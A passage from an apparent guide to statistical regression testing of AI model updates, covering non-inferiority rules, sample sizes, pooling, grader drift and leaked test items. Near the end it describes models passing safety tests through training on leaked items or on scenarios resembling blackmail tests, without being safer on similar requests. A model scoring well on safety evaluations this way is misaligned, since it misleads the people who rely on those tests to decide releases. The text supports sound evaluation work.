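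The change in the domain is the average of dᵢ, and its standard error is the standard deviation of dᵢ divided by √n, where n is the number of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against using the number of responses as n, because responses to the same question are not independent. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* has this problem, since its 500 pairs of runs come from 100 tasks. It acknowledges this and reports how many tasks gained and lost.

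Extra runs still make the comparison more precise. In Miller's example, where questions vary evenly from very easy to very hard, running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of a model's score by a third. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Extra runs can help more in a paired comparison, because the difficulty that both versions share cancels out. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since this changes the behaviour being tested.

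Items can be related too, which makes the naive standard error too small. Miller found that the correct standard error was nearly twice the naive one on a mathematics benchmark with the same problems in many languages, and three times as large on a reading test with many questions about each passage. In the invented evaluation, the 12 new failures might be rewordings of three requests. Counting each request once would leave three new failures against one fix, and p would rise from 0.0034 to 0.63. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a study of a small model that trains on tasks it proposes itself, avoids this problem in its release test by counting each family of related items once.

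### Non-inferiority

A test that finds no significant regression may still have missed a real one. If a domain has 30 items, and the new version fails four that the old one passed and fixes none, its failure rate has risen by 13 points but p is 0.125. A team that blocks only significant regressions would release this version, and a smaller test would make release even more likely.

Non-inferiority testing requires evidence that the new version is not worse than the old one by more than a tolerated loss, ε. The team sets ε for each domain before the test, for example at 2 percentage points. It releases the new version only if a confidence interval for the loss excludes losses greater than ε in every domain. In the formulas below, L is the observed loss, SE is its standard error, and 1.645 is the multiplier for a one-sided 95% bound.

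| Rule | Release if |
|---|---|
| Observed loss | L ≤ ε |
| No detected harm | L − 1.645 × SE ≤ ε |
| Non-inferiority | L + 1.645 × SE ≤ ε |

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) compare two release rules in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. If the true loss is 20 points, the tolerated loss is 5 and the standard error is 10, the "no detected harm" rule releases the new version 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority rule releases it less than 0.1% of the time.

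They also simulated updates in which one domain lost 2.2 points, slightly more than the tolerated loss of 2 points, and any other domains improved. Each domain had 512 items. The table shows how often each rule allowed the update to be released.

| Rule | 1 domain | 8 domains | 32 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed loss | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm, corrected for the number of domains | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
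| Non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

A loss of 2.2 points is barely over the limit, so the simulation is a hard test of the first two rules. The more useful lesson is that, in a search for harm, correcting for many domains makes each one harder to flag, so a harmful update gets through more often. Non-inferiority testing needs no such correction if every domain must pass, because a harmful version can be released only if its worst domain passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

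A more sophisticated release rule can't make up for a small test. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated evaluations with 20 to 200 items. A rule that allowed an observed drop of up to 3 points released 29–42% of the versions that had got worse, and a Bayesian rule still released 22–35%.

Testing many candidates on the same items also raises the chance of releasing a harmful one. When Zhang, Wu and Qian tested 100 harmful candidates and released any that passed, they released at least one 97.5% of the time, even though each test had an error rate of at most 5%. Dividing the 5% limit by the number of candidates lowered that rate to 3.0%. Alternatively, a team can use development items to choose one candidate, then test it once on separate items. If that candidate fails and is repaired, the team needs new items to test the repaired version.

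Statistics cannot determine how large a loss to tolerate. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes that operators cap the probability of severe harms, such as a dangerous clinical error, and that no benefit elsewhere can justify exceeding the cap. Under this rule, better handling of harmless requests in a regression test could not compensate for worse responses about suicide. A severe domain needs two limits, one on the loss since the last version and one on the failure rate itself, because a version that is no worse than its predecessor may still be too dangerous.

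Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, likewise recommend a separate release threshold for each category of risk, such as 0% security violations. They acknowledge that they set their trial's thresholds by intuition and that nobody knows how many runs are enough. A small test also can't establish that a model meets a threshold of zero. Their trial had 25 prompts, and a model that passed all 25 could still have a true failure rate as high as 11%.

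Tolerated losses add up over successive updates, as they can under the EU rule, so a team should also compare each new version with a fixed reference. *The Frontier Must Grow* tests each candidate on the test sets of all earlier releases and allows a drop of at most 5 points on any set. It also counts a check that wasn't run as failed, which would be a sensible rule for domains without any test items.

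### How many items each domain needs

If a version's true failure rate is 1%, the chance that it passes 300 independent items without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Zero failures in 300 items therefore shows with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%, while zero failures in 100 items shows only that it is at most about 3%. With only 100 items per domain, as in the invented evaluation, the failure rate in a domain could rise by more than 2 points without any result changing.

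The table gives approximate sizes for other purposes. The rows about detecting a rise assume an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided 5% test, and only the row labeled as corrected for ten domains includes that correction. The last two rows assume that the versions are equally safe, that 3.6% of results change, as in the invented evaluation, and that the team wants an 80% chance of passing.

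| Aim | Items in each domain |
|---|---|
| Detect a rise in failures from 1% to 3%, with independent samples | 770 per version |
| The same, corrected for ten domains | 1,300 per version |
| The same rise, uncorrected, if both versions answer the same items and the new one repeats every old failure | 400 |
| The same, if the versions have no failures in common | 780 |
| Show that the loss in one domain is below 2 points | 560 |
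| Show this in all ten domains at once | 1,200 |

Giving both versions the same items helps most when they tend to fail on the same ones. If they have no failures in common, it doesn't reduce the number of items each version must be run on.

The last row adds up to 12,000 items. If every domain must pass, the test needs no correction for false releases, but a safe update has ten chances to fail. Zhang, Wu and Qian had this problem when they applied their method to small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They had 35 to 37 test images per digit and tolerated a loss of 3 points. No update passed, even though some had raised average accuracy by almost a point.

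They used a very cautious bound that holds however often results change. For ten domains, a tolerance of 2 points and an 80% chance of passing, their formula requires about 69,000 items per domain. The figure of 1,200 is far lower because it depends on few results changing, which a pilot run can check.

If a team can't run enough items, it can test fewer domains thoroughly, accept a larger tolerated loss or keep the old version. It should choose before seeing the results, or it may be tempted to merge a domain that fails with one that passes so that the combined score passes. A short test chosen with item response theory (IRT) can serve as an early warning, but forty items are too few to show that the loss in every domain is within a small margin.

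### Partial pooling and the domain it can hide

Estimates from small domains are noisy, and the worst of ten will usually look worse than it is. Partial pooling corrects for this by pulling each domain's estimate towards the overall average:

pooled estimate = w × domain's own change + (1 − w) × average change, where w = τ²/(τ² + SE²).

Here τ is the typical size of real differences between domains, and SE is the standard error of the domain's own estimate. The noisier the estimate, the further it moves.

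In the invented evaluation, the bad domain got 11 points worse, with a standard error of about 3.4 points, and the average change was zero. If domains typically differ by 5 points, w is 0.68 and the pooled loss is 7.5 points. If they typically differ by 2 points, w is 0.25 and the pooled loss is only 2.8 points, so pooling can make a serious regression look almost tolerable.

The analyst can estimate τ from the domains themselves, but ten domains are too few for a precise estimate. Even if each domain's change were known exactly, the standard error would be about a quarter of τ. If nine domains are stable and one collapses, the usual bell-shaped distribution of effects fits badly and shrinks the estimated change in the collapsed domain, which matters most. The horseshoe prior from the ten-language study suits this pattern better.

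Pooled estimates help predict how each domain will do in a future test, because they correct for the fact that the worst result tends to be partly bad luck. The team shouldn't base a release decision on them alone. If a domain fails its own non-inferiority test but looks acceptable after pooling, the team should collect more items in that domain, since the improvement came from assumptions about the other domains.

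### The case against heavier models

Mixed models extend this idea to items. They treat item difficulties as draws from a common distribution, so the analyst estimates an average and a spread instead of 1,000 unrelated numbers. The main official guidance on mixed models is NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which recommends that evaluators state their statistical model and its assumptions.

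The objection to such methods is that two versions provide too little data. Two test-takers are too few to estimate the discriminations in the two-parameter model. Adding ten earlier versions from the same family helps less than it seems to, because they share much of their training. With so little data, the result depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions, just as the choice of τ reduced a loss of 7.5 points to 2.8.

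NIST's evidence doesn't fully answer this objection. NIST acknowledges that mixed models need more assumptions than simple averages, but replies that analysts can check some of those assumptions and that a well-specified model gives similar estimates with narrower intervals. However, it showed this with 22 leading models on three capability benchmarks, not with two related versions on safety items.

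A regression test needs only part of this method. It can leave out discrimination parameters and treat items, rather than models, as the sample. A thousand items are enough to estimate how much difficulty varies, and several runs per item show how much responses vary by chance. In an example from NIST, models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks. In one set, most of the variation was between questions, so more items would help most. In the other, the models were less consistent on each question, so more runs would help more.

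NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. A team deciding on an update usually cares about the wider population, because its users won't send the exact questions in the test. The team's confidence interval should therefore account for the uncertainty from testing only a sample of questions, even if the team has run each one a hundred times.

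The paired tests and non-inferiority intervals are enough for the release decision, and more people can check them than can check a mixed model. A mixed model is worth adding to plan the next test or to analyze runs, related items and domains together. If its results contradict the simple analysis, the team should find out which assumption is responsible before trusting either.

### Predicting which items will regress

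A test would take much less compute if evaluators could run only the items on which the model is likely to get worse. Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping items whose scores are unlikely to change. They ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times on 12,032 exam questions with some randomness and found that the scores on 5,604 never changed. Dropping these questions almost halved the test but kept 86% of the changes caused by one kind of compression and 89% of those caused by another.

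This shortcut is riskier for a new version with different training. Compression mostly changes responses that were already close to the boundary, but new training can change a response that was completely stable. For example, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra stopped refusing requests that might have looked unnecessary to test because earlier models had refused them.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested how well regressions can be predicted across six updates of open models, using six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. The signals they tested included each version's confidence in its answer and several measures of how far the new version's probabilities or internal states had moved from the old one's. No signal was best for every task and update, and combining signals rarely did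 better than the best single one.

The old version's confidence in its answers only partly predicted which ones an update would break. In the five updates between comparable models, low confidence predicted regressions on one multiple-choice benchmark with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.84. On a small programming benchmark, the AUC was only 0.44 to 0.64, but this estimate is imprecise because each update broke only 10 to 17 answers on that benchmark.

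The new version's confidence did better on multiple-choice questions, but mostly when the researchers already knew which answers the old version had got right. On the main benchmark, its AUC fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63 when they included all questions. Many signals also require access to a model's probabilities or internal states, which outside evaluators of closed models often lack. The study covers only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and includes no safety tasks. A reliable signal for refusals might still exist, but it is too early to design a test that depends on one.

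Evaluators can still use an imperfect signal to save money if every item keeps a known chance of selection. Suppose the old version is uncertain on 200 of 1,000 items. The evaluator could run all 200 and a random quarter of the other 800, counting each result from that quarter four times. This takes 400 items instead of 1,000 and still gives an unbiased estimate of the overall change. But it makes a rare regression among the 800 harder to detect, so evaluators should run every item in domains where failures would be severe.

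The old version's results shouldn't determine the selection in any other way. In Cacioli's data, results didn't get reliably worse on any question that Llama 3 had answered correctly in at most two of ten runs, or reliably better on any it had answered correctly in at least eight. This is partly unavoidable because a score near zero has little room to fall. A test made up of the old version's failures would favour the new one, as with the user-flagged cases in the GPT-6 Astra card.

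### Keeping the test comparable

A regression test has to last through many updates, during which the grader, the test items and the models' training data may all change. The grader is the easiest to control. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (formerly the network of AI safety institutes), advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and grader whenever they compare versions. The guide mainly covers capability tests and leaves out refusal tests, but the advice applies equally to safety tests.

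A team has to store every response, not just its grade, so that a new grader can regrade the old responses. Suppose one grader marked 3% of the old version's responses unsafe in March, and its replacement marks 5% of the new version's responses unsafe in June. If the new grader also marks 5% of the stored March responses unsafe, the apparent regression came from the change of grader. The team should mix old and new responses and hide which version wrote each one. Experts should also check a sample from each version, in case the grader's error rates differ between them.

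The network's guide allows evaluators to adapt prompts to each model to measure the best it can do. A regression test for users should instead run each version with the system prompt and settings that users will get. A second run of the new version with the old settings can show whether a change came from the model or from the set-up.

A team can renew the test and still compare results with earlier versions by keeping a stable set of anchor items in each domain and adding new items at every update. Both the old and new versions of the model should answer the new items while the old version is still available.

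Averages mislead when models are tested on different problems. Truong and Koyejo describe a programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench, that has grown to 1,055 problems. Older models were tested on only the first 713 or 880, and the newer models tend to be more capable. Comparing their averages would therefore mix differences between models with differences between problems. Comparing models only on the problems they were all tested on avoids this.

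Anchor items can also drift, because a developer may change its policy, a copyright may expire, or a once-obscure request may become common. The team should reread the anchors at each update, especially any whose results move in the opposite direction from the rest of their domain. If the correct response to an item has changed, the team should remove it from the core and recalculate earlier scores without it. The team should keep an item if only the model's behaviour has changed, because removing it would hide the kind of change the test was built to find.

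Leaked items are harder to recognise. A new version trained on an item and a safe response to it can pass that item without being safer on similar requests. One check is to write an unseen item to match each anchor item and give both to each version. The two items contain the same kind of request at about the same difficulty, but with different details and wording.

| Version | Safe on anchor items | Safe on unseen twins |
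|---|---|---|
| Old | 90% | 89% |
| New | 97% | 90% |

In this invented case, the new version gained 7 points on the anchors but only 1 on the twins. The old version had already scored 1 point higher on the anchors because they were easier, and that gap grew by 6 points. If all the responses are treated as independent, this growth is only 1.5 standard errors with 200 pairs. With 800 pairs it would be 3, which is good evidence of a leak. The check assumes that the old version had not seen the anchors either. If it had, the check could miss the leak because the gap might not change.

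Keeping test data secret reduces the risk. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that NIST started a programme in July that tests models on data their developers can't see. Evaluators who use a company's API have less protection, because each prompt reaches the company's servers. They can hold back some of the twins and use each set only once.

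Twins detect training on particular items, but they may miss training on a narrow type of item. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail tests. A twin of a blackmail item would be another blackmail item, and the model would probably pass both. Each domain therefore also needs some fresh items that differ from the anchors in setting, format and kind of temptation.
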